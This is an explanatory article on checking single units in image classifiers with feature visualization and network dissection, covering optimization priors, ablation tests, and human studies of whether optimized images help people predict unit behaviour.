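# Feature visualization and network dissection as checks on single units in vision models

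## What a unit is and what checking one could show

Feature visualization and network dissection are two methods for finding out what a single component of an image-recognition network responds to. Both belong to interpretability, the study of what trained networks have learned and how they arrive at their outputs. Feature visualization produces a synthetic image that excites the component as strongly as possible. Network dissection assigns the component a word, such as "lamp", from a list of concepts that people have marked in photographs. Researchers still disagree about how much such an image or word establishes about the network.

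### From pixels to activation maps

An image classifier takes a photograph and returns a score for each of a fixed set of categories, such as "bedroom" or "ski resort". The photograph is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. In a convolutional network, the first layer holds a set of filters, which are small blocks of numbers called weights. The network lays a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, adds up the products, and typically replaces a negative sum with zero. It repeats this across the whole image with the same weights. The results form a new grid, called an activation map, whose numbers are large where the patch resembles the filter's pattern and small or zero elsewhere. A filter and its activation map make up one channel.

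The second layer filters these maps as the first filtered the pixels. Each of its filters takes input from a small neighbourhood in the maps below, so a channel there can respond to a combination, such as a vertical edge meeting a horizontal one. Between some layers, a pooling step shrinks the maps by keeping one value per neighbourhood, usually the largest. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) studies a network whose first layer has 96 channels with maps of 55 by 55 positions. The last convolutional layer has 256 channels with maps of 13 by 13, which pooling reduces to 6 by 6. Two "fully connected" layers of 4,096 neurons each follow. Each of these neurons takes input from everything in the layer below and outputs one number, with no position attached. A final layer turns those numbers into category scores. To set all the weights, a training algorithm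 goes through labelled photographs, 2.4 million in this case, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error in the scores.

A unit is one channel of a convolutional layer, or one neuron of a fully connected layer or of a transformer. A unit's activation is its output for a given input. A channel outputs a whole map of numbers, so getting one number per image means taking the map's maximum or its average, as *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes. The choice can matter because a small lamp in the corner of a photograph may give a high maximum but a low average.

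A channel can become a lamp detector even though nothing in this design is specific to lamps. Its weights are the same at every position, so it can detect a lamp on either side of the bed. In the deeper layers, it also responds to a patch of the image large enough to contain a lamp. Zhou and colleagues measured the size of this patch by covering small squares of each photograph, in about 5,000 different places, and recording when the activation changed. A unit in the last pooled layer depended on a region about 72 pixels across, out of the 195 it could in theory reach. Training can also favour a lamp channel because lamps are common in bedrooms and rare on ski slopes, so the channel helps to separate the two. A wheel channel can likewise help to identify bicycles. But the network doesn't have to represent lamps in one channel, and could instead spread them over fifty, each of which also helps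 to represent other things.

### Two methods, a picture and a word

Activation maximization is the search for inputs that maximize a unit's activation. The simplest version runs a large set of photographs through the network and keeps those that activate the unit most, called the unit's top photographs. These can be ambiguous. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) gives the example of a photograph of a bird on a branch, which doesn't show whether the unit responds to the bird or the branch. Feature visualization computes a new image instead, usually by starting from random noise and changing the pixels step by step to increase the activation. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article that did much to popularize the method, argues that optimization is useful because it separates what causes the activation from what merely accompanies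 it. If the unit responds to birds, the optimized image should show something like feathers and need not show a branch. A person still has to decide what the image depicts.

Network dissection uses a labelled dataset to decide which concept a unit detects. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled a dataset of photographs in which most of the labels, from lamps and legs to wood and sky, come with an exact outline. The method records a unit's activation map on every photograph, marks the regions where the unit is most active, and compares them with the outlines. The concept with the best overlap becomes the unit's label, provided the overlap passes a threshold. Only concepts in the dataset can become labels, so a unit that reliably detects something else will still score badly. Bau and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

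### Directions, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Both methods are used here to explain single units, but one could instead explain directions. A direction is a weighted combination of the units in a layer, such as 0.8 times one channel plus 0.6 times another. A single unit is the simplest direction, with a weight of one on that unit and zero on all others. A direction may track a concept even when no single unit does.

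Whether single units deserve special attention depends partly on the layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, explain that units are natural pieces where the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately, such as one that sets negative values to zero. In a transformer's residual stream, the running sum that every layer reads from and adds to, no operation singles out individual coordinates, so a feature may lie along any direction.

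In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has units, so features share units. A layer of 256 channels might store a thousand features as directions that are nearly at right angles, and a single channel would then respond to several unrelated concepts. Such a unit is polysemantic, while one that responds to a single concept is monosemantic. Superposition remains a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic units can also arise in a network that has enough units for all its features.

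A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active entries from a large dictionary of directions. Researchers train one hoping that each entry will respond to one concept where the original units do not. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) also uses "unit" for these entries and for any other single number computed from the input. Much of what holds for checking a channel therefore holds for checking a dictionary entry.

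### Where the idea came from

Neuroscientists were asking what single cells respond to before these networks existed. In 1958, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from a cell in a cat's visual cortex while projecting light and dark spots into the animal's eye. *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, recounts that after hours without success they slid in a black dot and the cell began firing rapidly. It was responding to the faint, straight shadow cast by the edge of the glass slide, not to the dot. *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1959) described cells that respond to lines at particular angles. Later work on single units is open to the same mistake, because researchers can find an image that activates a unit and still be wrong about which part of the image matters.

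Half a century later, in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), Erhan, Bengio and colleagues used computation to search for such preferred stimuli. They reasoned that the pattern a unit responds to most could be a good first approximation of what the unit does, and that the search need not be limited to existing images. Their small networks had learned without labels from handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and from patches of natural images 12 pixels wide. To their surprise, most of nine random starting points led to roughly the same pattern. This was no longer true with patches 20 pixels wide, and they suspected that the method had worked only because the earlier images were so simple. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) nonetheless applied the approach to classifiers of ordinary photographs.

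A 2014 study by Zhou and colleagues did much to strengthen the case that single units act as detectors. They trained a network to distinguish 205 kinds of scene, without object labels. Then they showed crowd workers the 60 image regions that activated each unit most strongly, and asked them to name the common theme and mark the regions that did not fit. In the last pooling layer, 15 units detected buildings, 9 detected people, and 6 detected lamps, each a different type. A network of the same design trained on object categories instead, many of them animals, had 15 units that detected dogs.

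The number of units that detected a given object correlated only moderately (0.54) with how often that object occurs in scene photographs. It correlated more strongly (0.84) with the number of scene categories for which the object was the most useful clue, so the network had mostly acquired detectors for things that helped with its task. However, 115 of the 256 units detected no object, and the study could not determine whether they reflected incomplete learning or some other code, perhaps one built on textures or parts.

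### Nobody chose the concepts

The labels in training fix the meaning of only the final scores. As Barez and colleagues put it, people specify how models learn, but not what they learn. The "bedroom" score stands for bedrooms because the training algorithm corrected it whenever it was wrong about bedrooms, but the algorithm never corrected a unit for being wrong about lamps.

There is no official list of what a network's units mean, which makes checking a unit both worthwhile and hard. A network may have learned to use a clue that its makers would reject if they knew of it. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, mentions a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Testing its accuracy on similar photographs would not expose this, but looking inside the network might. Any label for a unit is still a hypothesis,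 and there may be no word for what the unit responds to. Freiesleben reviews evidence that networks also rely on patterns, such as fine textures, that predict the category well but that people do not use. People checking units also tend to find the concepts they expect, such as lamps or wheels.

### Four claims of rising strength

Suppose that a check has turned up a unit with a lamp-like optimized image and the label "lamp". Someone might draw any of these conclusions from it:

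1. This input excites the unit most.
2. The unit responds to lamps and to little else.
3. The network uses the unit for lamps.
4. The model reasons as described: it called this photograph a bedroom because it contained a bed and a lamp.

People move from one of these claims to the next without noticing, and evidence that supports one may not support the next. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, similarly distinguish what a component represents, whether the network uses it, what role it plays, and how the roles fit together. They think that neuroscientists had to learn these distinctions slowly, and that research on vision networks has developed in much the same way.

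The claim that an input excites a unit most is only about activations. Sorting a dataset by activation shows which of its photographs excite the unit most. For an optimized image, one has to compare its activation with those of the top photographs and of images from other runs, because the search can stop at a local maximum. Even a correct answer describes only the unit's strongest responses. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the nine highest-scoring photographs, a common number to look at, may reflect just one of several things the unit responds to.

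Showing that a unit responds to lamps and little else requires its activations, including the middling ones, on many images with lamps and many without. The claim could be wrong because some lamps don't activate the unit or because other things do. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) reports a test of this sort on a scene classifier whose training labels included "runway" and "hangar" but no airplanes. Dissection labelled unit 150 as an airplane detector. On ImageNet, a separate collection of object photographs, a threshold on that unit's activation distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. That is good evidence of a real link to airplanes, but the threshold still misclassified about one image in seven, averaged over the two groups, and its accuracy would probably have been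 lower if the other objects had been only birds and helicopters.

A unit's response to a concept does not show that the network uses that response, because a network can carry information that has no effect on its output. Freiesleben therefore says that a unit represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and removing or altering it changes the part the concept plays in the prediction. The standard test is ablation, which sets the unit's activation to zero and measures what changes. In their scene classifier, Bau and colleagues removed the four units, out of 512 in the layer, that mattered most for "ski resort". Dissection had labelled them as detectors of snow, mountains, houses and trees. Accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing would score 50%. Removing the 20 most important units lowered it to 53.5% but hardly changed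 accuracy over all 365 categories, which suggests the damage was specific to ski resorts.

This is good evidence that the network uses those units, but it does not quite show that the snow unit contributes *snow*. It might contribute brightness or large pale areas. A sharper test would use a unit's proposed role to predict which images its removal should affect. Removing a lamp unit, for example, should reduce performance on bedrooms with lamps and leave performance on bedrooms without them mostly unchanged. Ablation can also overstate a component's importance. Hu and colleagues cite work on zebra finches in which briefly silencing a brain region stopped the birds' song at once, while permanent damage to the same region stopped it only for a time. The sudden silencing had disrupted circuits downstream. In artificial networks, ablation can instead understate a component's importance when later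 components compensate for its loss.

The claim about reasoning needs the most evidence because it concerns several units and how they depend on each other. Hu and colleagues describe a comparable problem in mice, where cells in both halves of a motor region keep a planned movement ready. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to its earlier pattern, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover in time. Both results were needed to show that each half could hold the plan and restore it in the other. For the bedroom photograph, an equivalent test would have to show that the bed unit and the lamp unit feed the "bedroom" score, that changing either one shifts the score by the predicted amount, and that no other route, such as a unit for carpet texture, would have produced the same answer without them.

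## Computing an image that excites a unit most

The claim that an input excites a unit most is the weakest of the four, but establishing it for an optimized image still takes some work. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, so nobody can try every combination. Feature visualization instead searches by making small improvements to an image. The result depends on the quantity it maximizes, its starting point, and the images it can reach.

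### Choosing what to maximize

A channel outputs a map of activations, so we can maximize either the activation at one position or the total over the map. Maximizing one position gives a single copy of the preferred pattern, in the part of the image that affects that position. Maximizing the total tends to fill the image with copies, since each one adds to the total. Most of the images in *Feature Visualization* come from this whole-channel objective. If such an image shows forty eyes, the repetition may come from the objective, and one eye in a photograph may be enough to activate the unit.

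The search can raise either the score or the probability of one of the network's categories. A final operation called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. The probability of "bedroom" therefore rises when other scores fall, even if nothing in the image looks more like a bedroom. *Feature Visualization* reports better images from the raw scores, called logits, though this may just be because softmax makes the search harder.

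It is also hard to find an image that excites one unit alone when the activations of many units rise and fall together. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) computed images for a model that predicts activity across the human cortex from video. When they maximized the predicted activity of one brain region, the images tended to raise it in many regions at once, so they subtracted the average prediction for the rest of the cortex. The same subtraction would work for channels, but the image would then show what excites a channel more than the others, rather than simply what excites it.

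### Climbing the gradient

The search usually starts from random noise. Write a(x) for the activation that an image x produces. For every pixel value, one can calculate how much a(x) would change if that value rose slightly, and these rates of change together make up the gradient. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes the weight adjustments in training, yields the whole gradient in one backward pass. Training holds the photographs fixed and changes the weights. Feature visualization holds the weights fixed and changes the image:

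new x = x + η × (gradient of a at x)

The learning rate η sets the size of each step. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) notes that the person running the search must choose this rate and a stopping rule, such as a maximum number of steps. The activation generally has many local peaks, and the search may not reach the highest. *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) shows three stages of one search, for a sparse-autoencoder entry that responds to golf balls. The image begins as noise, then circular shapes emerge, and finally they take on a golf ball's texture.

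In practice the search maximizes the activation minus a penalty:

x* = the x that maximizes a(x) − λR(x)

R(x) is large for images that look unnatural by some definition, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Any assumption about what images should look like is called a prior, whether it is applied as a penalty or as a limit on which images the search covers.

### Two units small enough to solve by hand

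For example, a unit with two inputs might compute 3x₁ + 4x₂. Its gradient is (3, 4) everywhere, so the search would increase the activation forever unless something limited the input. If the input vector can have a length of at most 1, the best input is (0.6, 0.8), which points in the same direction as the weights and gives an activation of 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. Starting from (0, 0) with a learning rate of 0.1, the search reaches this input in two steps, passing through (0.3, 0.4). The optimized input has the same proportions as the weights, so it accurately shows what this unit computes.

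Adding a heavy penalty on differences between the two inputs, as one might to obtain a smooth image, changes the best input to (0.71, 0.71), with activation 4.95. The activation is only 1% lower, but the image no longer shows that the second input counts for more than the first. A prior can therefore hide a real property of a unit even when it barely lowers the activation.

A unit that computes max(x₁, x₂) responds to either input. If the search starts at (0.3, 0.2), only x₁ affects the output, so the search raises x₁ and ends at (1, 0). If it starts at (0.2, 0.3), it ends at (0, 1). Both results have an activation of 1, but neither run reveals the other result. Averaging the two gives a worse input, (0.5, 0.5), with an activation of only 0.5.

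One remedy is to compute several images together and add a diversity term, which penalizes them for being alike. In this example, the term would favour the pair (1, 0) and (0, 1) over two copies of either. Comparing pixels would be too crude for real networks, since a shifted copy of the same pattern would count as different. *Feature Visualization* instead multiplies the activation maps of each pair of channels position by position and puts the sum of the products in a table. The table shows which patterns occur together but not where, and the diversity term penalizes images with similar tables.

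In GoogLeNet, a 22-layer classifier, a single run for one unit produced an image that seemed to show the top of a dog's head, with two eyes. Some of the diverse images had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responds mostly to fur. The photographs that excited the unit most were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. For another unit, diverse images showed cats, foxes and cars. But a diversity term can introduce differences unrelated to the unit, such as stray eyes. Even the linear unit above, which has one preferred input, would yield two different images if the diversity term were weighted heavily enough.

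### Why plain ascent gives noise

Without a prior, gradient ascent on pixels rarely produces a recognizable image. It mostly produces speckle and fine repeating patterns, even though the unit responds strongly to them. Tuning the learning rate does not help. These patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are images with alterations that people barely notice but that drastically change a network's output.

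Part of the reason is that photographs are a tiny fraction of all possible images. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, but plain ascent adjusts each pixel separately, with nothing to keep neighbours similar. The network's design also matters. Suppose that a filter three pixels wide moves across the image two pixels at a time. Along a row, its placements overlap at every other pixel, so the gradient tends to be larger there. Max pooling has a related effect, because only the largest value in each neighbourhood receives any gradient. Each step of the search adds some of the resulting checkerboard pattern to the image. *Feature Visualization* treats these effects of the network's design as an important part of the explanation but not a complete one.

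### Smoothing, shaking and waves

The most direct way to reduce noise in the image is to penalize differences between neighbouring pixels, a quantity called total variation, or to blur the image slightly after each step. Both methods also suppress real edges. A bilateral filter preserves edges somewhat better because it smooths within areas of similar colour but not across their borders.

Another remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step. The pattern then has to excite the unit in all these versions, so speckle that depends on exact pixel alignment no longer works. However, this also obscures any real preference finer than the random changes, such as a response to lines at one precise angle.

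Another remedy is to adjust the wave patterns that make up an image instead of its pixels. Any image is a sum of striped waves, from very broad to very fine, and the Fourier transform converts between pixels and waves. The search can take larger steps for the broad waves and treat colours in a similar way. Changing one broad wave alters the whole image coherently. This leaves the peaks unchanged but affects which one the search reaches first. Fine detail can still appear if the gradient keeps favouring it. In 2017, it was unclear whether the change of variables only speeds up the search or also acts as a prior.

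The recipe in *Feature Visualization* builds the image from waves and applies random changes to it at each step. It runs for 2,560 steps with Adam, a form of gradient ascent that adapts the step size for each variable, at a learning rate of 0.05. Each step pads the image by 16 pixels, shifts it by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels, and crops the padding.

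Bladon and Bent used a version of this recipe and found two adjustments useful. First, they started at low resolution so that the overall layout settled before fine detail became available. This raised their measure of how selectively an image drove a face-responsive region from 3.6 to 13.3. Second, they worked in grey, which avoided a pink and teal texture that appeared in colour. The predicted activation hardly differed (0.339 in grey, 0.343 in colour).

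### Image generators as priors

One can train a second network to produce natural images instead of describing them by hand. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into a realistic picture. Two of them, Dosovitskiy and Brox, had earlier trained it to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the activations of one layer in a classifier called CaffeNet. The search adjusts the code rather than the pixels. It maximizes a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖, where G(y) is the picture made from code y, a is the unit's activation, ‖y‖ is the code's length as a vector, and λ is 0.005. It also keeps each number in the code within the range typical of real photographs.

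The results looked far more like photographs than earlier ones. They were best when the network under study was CaffeNet itself. They were also good for a network of nearly the same design that classifies scenes, but worse for GoogLeNet and worse again for a 50-layer ResNet. Nguyen and colleagues could not tell whether this was because the generator suits only networks like the one it came from or because gradients deteriorate in deeper networks.

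They looked for the training photographs nearest to their images and found no sign that the generator was copying. That doesn't show how much the generator contributes, since a generator can add plausible detail without copying any one photograph. Bladon and Bent avoided generators because a face in the result might come from the generator's tendency to draw faces rather than from the part of the model under study.

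### Fixing the strength of the waves

An image can be described as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) applied the 2017 recipe to a vision transformer and averaged the magnitudes over ten images for each of 1,000 categories. The fine waves were much stronger than in photographs. This was not true of images made with older networks such as VGG.

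MACO sets every Fourier magnitude of the image to its average over ImageNet photographs and searches only for the phases. This choice follows experiments which found that people recognize objects mainly by phase. MACO has no penalty weight to tune and needs only two random changes to the image, crops and added noise. But it gives every image the same overall amount of fine detail, whether the unit responds to gravel or to clear sky. A transparency mask makes this less visible by hiding areas that the search hardly changed.

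To evaluate MACO, Fel and colleagues computed 500 images for category scores in each of three networks and counted how often six other classifiers named the intended category. For a standard vision transformer, the classifiers named it for 48% to 84% of MACO's images, against 25% to 62% of images from the 2017 recipe. MACO's images were also closer to photographs of the category, with a distance of 1,097 in the network's own features against 1,817. The gain was smaller on FID, which compares whole collections of images (242 against 258, where lower is better). An experiment with 174 people also favoured MACO. All of these tests used category scores, so they give little evidence about units in the middle of a network, which have no category name to check against.

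### Matching the statistics of photographs

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) searches for an image whose activations in the network have a similar distribution to those of about 50 reference images, instead of maximizing the activation. The references for a category are random photographs of it, and those for a hidden unit are the crops that activate it most.

VITAL sorts a channel's activations in the current image and in the references, then pairs the two lists. If the image has activations of 5, 1 and 3 at three positions and the references have 8, 2 and 4, the 5 should move towards 8, the 3 towards 4 and the 1 towards 2. The pattern may appear anywhere, but VITAL penalizes the image if it has more strong activations than the references. This discourages the repetition common in older visualizations. For hidden units, VITAL also weights each activation by how much it contributes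 to the unit, so grass behind an animal counts for little if the unit responds to ears.

Görgün and colleagues computed images for ImageNet categories and tested whether the network under study assigned each image to the right category, and whether CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with captions, did too. For comparison, the table includes CLIP's accuracy on real photographs.

| Network | Images | Network's own accuracy | CLIP's accuracy |
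|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 2017 recipe | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| ResNet50 | MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| ResNet50 | VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| ResNet50 | Photographs | – | 69.1% |
| ViT-L-16 (transformer) | 2017 recipe | 25.3% | 1.7% |
| ViT-L-16 (transformer) | MACO | 44.3% | 3.9% |
| ViT-L-16 (transformer) | VITAL | 99.8% | 68.2% |
| ViT-L-16 (transformer) | Photographs | – | 64.8% |

The column for CLIP's accuracy is more informative than the one for the network's own, because CLIP played no part in computing the images. VITAL copies the internal statistics that correctly labelled photographs produce in the network, so the network's own accuracy on VITAL's images is almost bound to be high. People in two studies, with 58 and 42 participants, also preferred VITAL's images. MACO does much worse here than in the tests by Fel and colleagues. The networks, image sizes and judges all differed, and such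 a large gap suggests that results depend heavily on the set-up.

VITAL's main weakness is its dependence on its references. When Görgün and colleagues contaminated the references with 20 images from other categories, CLIP's accuracy fell from 66.6% to 47.3%, while the network's own accuracy stayed at 99.9%. Computing an image was meant to separate the bird from the branch. VITAL relies on its contribution weights for that separation, and if they are wrong, the branch will reappear in the image.

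Grouping a unit's top reference crops by similarity and computing one image per group can produce diverse images. For one channel, this gave separate images for a burrito and a dog's body. The method takes about 40 seconds for a category and two to three minutes for a hidden unit, compared with 23 to 28 seconds for MACO.

### A distribution instead of a best image

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, object to looking for a single best image at all, because the highest peak may be unlike anything that normally activates the unit. They look for a distribution of images instead. It must reach a chosen average activation while departing as little as possible from the distribution of natural images, p(x). They measure the departure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the new probability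 of an image and its old one. The solution is

q(x) = p(x) × exp(βa(x)) / Z

where β controls how strongly activation counts and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose that 1% of photographs show lamps and give an activation of 5, and all others give 0. With β = 1, each lamp photograph gains a factor of e⁵, about 148, and lamps rise from 1% to 60% of the distribution. If a strange texture found in one photograph in a million also gives an activation of 5, it gains the same factor, and lamps remain 10,000 times as common. The samples will show what usually activates the unit and will almost never show the texture.

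EnergyDPS draws such samples with a diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture by gradually removing the noise. At each step, the method estimates the finished picture, computes the gradient of the activation there, and uses it to adjust the picture slightly. This only approximates the formula, because the exact correction at each step cannot be computed in general.

Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on 100 dictionary entries that a variant of a sparse autoencoder learned from the image model DINOv3. They matched the methods' images for activation and had four people and two AI models rate, from 1 to 4, how clearly four images shared a concept. Every rater scored EnergyDPS above MACO, but the margin varied widely among the people. One gave 2.90 against 2.77, and another gave 3.57 against 1.02. The paper also describes its MACO baseline as optimizing pixels directly, which MACO does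 not do, so the comparison needs caution. EnergyDPS took 96 seconds per image, and the baseline took 48.

Replacing the diffusion model with one trained only on faces lowered an automatic score for image quality from 0.58 to 0.48, which confirms that the result depends on the prior. In another case, images with a moderate activation showed a tennis court and those with a high activation showed a tennis ball, so a method that only maximizes activation would have missed the court.

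### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers, 768 of them in the common ViT-B16 model. In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) maximized one entry of the list, summed over all patches. They first tried the keys, queries and values, which control how patches exchange information, and obtained mostly high-frequency noise. The feed-forward layers, which expand each list to 3,072 numbers and apply a nonlinear function to each number separately, worked much better. Images optimized for units there showed edges and textures in early layers and whole objects in late ones. The method combined a total variation penalty with random shifts, random colour changes and added noise, and they applied it to 38 models.

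They suspect that 768 numbers are too few for everything the model represents, so that each number mixes several concepts. Barez and colleagues' point about where a network treats units separately fits the same pattern. On both explanations, the problem is the choice of unit, which a better optimizer would not fix.

In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) found the six units that contributed most to the predicted category of each photograph, used MACO to compute an image that excites all six, and gave that image to the classifier. For 92% of these images, ResNet-50 predicted the same category as it had for the photograph. A vision transformer did so for only 11%. When the researchers used entries of a sparse autoencoder instead of the transformer's own units, the figure rose to 99%. The optimizer was the same, so the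 increase came from optimizing for different directions. For ResNet-50, the autoencoder lowered the figure to 83%, so autoencoder entries don't always give better images.

The use of top-activating photographs also needs adjusting for transformers. In early layers, a dictionary entry may be active in just one patch, so the whole photograph reveals little about what activates it. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) therefore shows the most active patches instead.

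Settings generally carry over poorly between networks. Fel and colleagues report that the 2017 recipe needed about a dozen random changes to work on networks like VGG, and that no number of them made it work on modern ones. VITAL also needs adjusting for each network. Görgün and colleagues weighted the last block of layers at 1 for ResNet50, 100 for DenseNet121 and 0.1 for the transformer ViT-L-32. If default settings produce noise on a new model, they may simply be unsuitable for it, and the noise may reveal nothing about the unit.

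### Readability against activation

Each of these methods requires choosing how strong a prior to use. Fel and colleagues measured the prior's effect by removing parts of MACO one after another on a transformer called FlexiViT. The average category score, which measures how strongly the images excited the output, was 5.1 with the full method. It rose to 8.2 without the mask and the random crops, and to 11.7 without the added noise as well. The images also became less natural, as their distance from real photographs grew from 572 to 707.

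Among all possible inputs, the one that excites a unit most is usually unreadable. A readable optimized image is the one that excites the unit most among images that the chosen prior counts as natural. This image is often more useful, since the network will mostly process photographs. But Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a unit and how recognizable it was. They also chose the settings that gave the best-looking images, so the clarity of an image is weak evidence that the unit represents anything clear.

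The strength of the prior should depend on the purpose. A weak prior is safer for finding an unexpected clue, such as a fine texture, because a strong one may replace the texture with a plausible object. Zhou and colleagues concede that their natural-image prior can miss evidence that matters to the model but looks unnatural. For a first guess about a unit in a large modern network, a strong prior may be the only way to get a readable image. It helps to run both. If feathers appear under a weak prior and a whole bird under a strong one, the unit probably accounts for the feathers, while the rest of the bird may come from the prior. Neither image shows whether the network handles real photographs in the same way.

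### Recognizing a failed run

The simplest check is to compare an optimized image with the unit's top photographs, and the optimized image often produces lower activation. Görgün and colleagues computed images for 90 hidden units in ResNet50 and compared them with each unit's 50 top photographs. A randomly chosen optimized image had higher activation than a randomly chosen top photograph about 26% of the time for MACO, 31% for the 2017 recipe and 56% for VITAL. The first two methods are designed to maximize activation, so with these settings they mostly failed to do what they were designed for.

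Outperforming random noise is weak evidence that an image strongly excites a unit, because noise may itself suppress the unit. For a motion-responsive brain region, Bladon and Bent obtained a predicted activation of 0.49 from their best image and −0.21 from noise, so nearly a third of the gap came from the low baseline. For the face region, they also tried a real portrait, which gave 0.08 against 0.34 for the optimized image. This gap shows that the search worked, but the higher activation may come from patterns that no photograph contains. If shifting the image by a few pixels or blurring it slightly makes the activation collapse, the activation probably came from speckle.

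Another warning sign is that different units give similar images. The noise that Ghiasi and colleagues obtained from keys, queries and values looked much the same in early and late layers, so it could not have shown what was particular to each unit. Computing images for a few unrelated units with the same settings will reveal this problem quickly.

Runs that disagree are harder to interpret, because a unit like max(x₁, x₂) gives different results even when every run succeeds. If each result resembles some of the unit's top photographs, the unit probably responds to several things. If none does, the search more likely stopped at poor local peaks. This check requires keeping all the runs. Bladon and Bent show five runs per region, but for the face region they replaced one with the clearest face their method had produced, which makes the runs look more consistent than they were.

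An image that excites its target may not be specific to it. Bladon and Bent computed an image for the visual area V3 using an objective that penalized activity elsewhere, but its predicted activation was 0.18 in V3 and 0.25 in the neighbouring area V4. It may well be the best image the search could find for V3, but nobody could use it to tell the two areas apart.

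## Testing what people learn from the images

An optimized image can strongly activate its target unit and still give the viewer a wrong idea of the unit, or none. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) reported what they believed was the first experiment on whether such images help people predict how units inside a network behave. They reasoned that someone who understands a unit should be able to tell which of two unfamiliar photographs will activate it more. Later studies reused their test, made it harder, automated it, and eventually found a flaw in it.

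### The forced-choice test

In each trial, a participant sees two groups of nine reference images for one unit. The images on the right activate the unit strongly, and those on the left activate it very weakly. Two query images appear between the groups. Both are photographs that aren't among the references, and one activates the unit strongly while the other activates it weakly. The participant picks the one they think activates the unit more and rates their confidence from 1 to 3. The screen then shows the correct answer.

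The references can be optimized images or photographs, but the queries are always photographs. If the references on the right all contain something like a glowing lampshade, and one query shows a lamp on a bedside table, the choice is easy. The participant doesn't have to name what the references have in common. Because the network's activations determine the correct answer, the experimenter doesn't have to interpret the unit either.

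Someone who learns nothing from the references should be right on 50% of trials. To interpret higher scores, suppose that participants know the answer on a share k of the trials and guess on the rest. If a guess succeeds with probability b, then

score = k + (1 − k) × b, so k = (score − b) / (1 − b)

With b at 50%, a score of 80% means participants knew the answer on 60% of trials. This model is crude, since people often have a hunch rather than knowledge, but it helps compare tests where guessing succeeds at different rates.

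### Photographs against optimized images

Borowski and colleagues studied GoogLeNet and measured a channel's activation as the average of its map. In their first experiment, ten people familiar with convolutional networks judged 45 channels. They were right on 82% of trials when the references were optimized images from the 2017 recipe, and on 92% when the references were photographs that strongly activate the channel. They were also more confident with photographs and answered almost four seconds faster. Without any references, they did little better than chance. By the formula above, they got the answer from the photographs on 84% of trials and from the optimized images on 64%.

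This result surprised Borowski and colleagues, who had included the photographs only as a baseline. The optimized images activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs did, so failed optimization doesn't explain the result. When they stopped the optimization early, at the activation level that photographs reach, the images had little contrast and showed hardly anything meaningful.

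Photographs may have had an unfair advantage as references because the queries were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues argue that the test is still the right one because people mostly want to know how a network treats real photographs. That seems fair for judging practical use. But the test can't measure the main advantage optimized images are meant to have, which is separating what a unit responds to from what usually appears with it. Someone who thinks a unit responds to whole birds will usually pick the same query as someone who knows it responds to feathers.

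A second experiment, with 23 people and 80 channels, varied the number of references. With a single strongly activating reference, participants scored 73% with photographs and 64% with optimized images. With nine strong and nine weak references, they scored 91% and 72%. The layout was then the same as in the first experiment, but the score for optimized images was ten points lower, so the first experiment's 82% may not hold for other units and other people. The 10 experts did no better than the 13 lay participants (p = 0.44), though a study of this size could easily miss a modest difference.

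Results differed greatly between channels. For one channel, only four of ten participants were right with optimized images, but nine were right with photographs. For another, the numbers were reversed. In both cases, the unhelpful reference images were very varied, and it was hard to see what they had in common. Looking at both kinds of image is therefore worthwhile, even though photographs are better on average.

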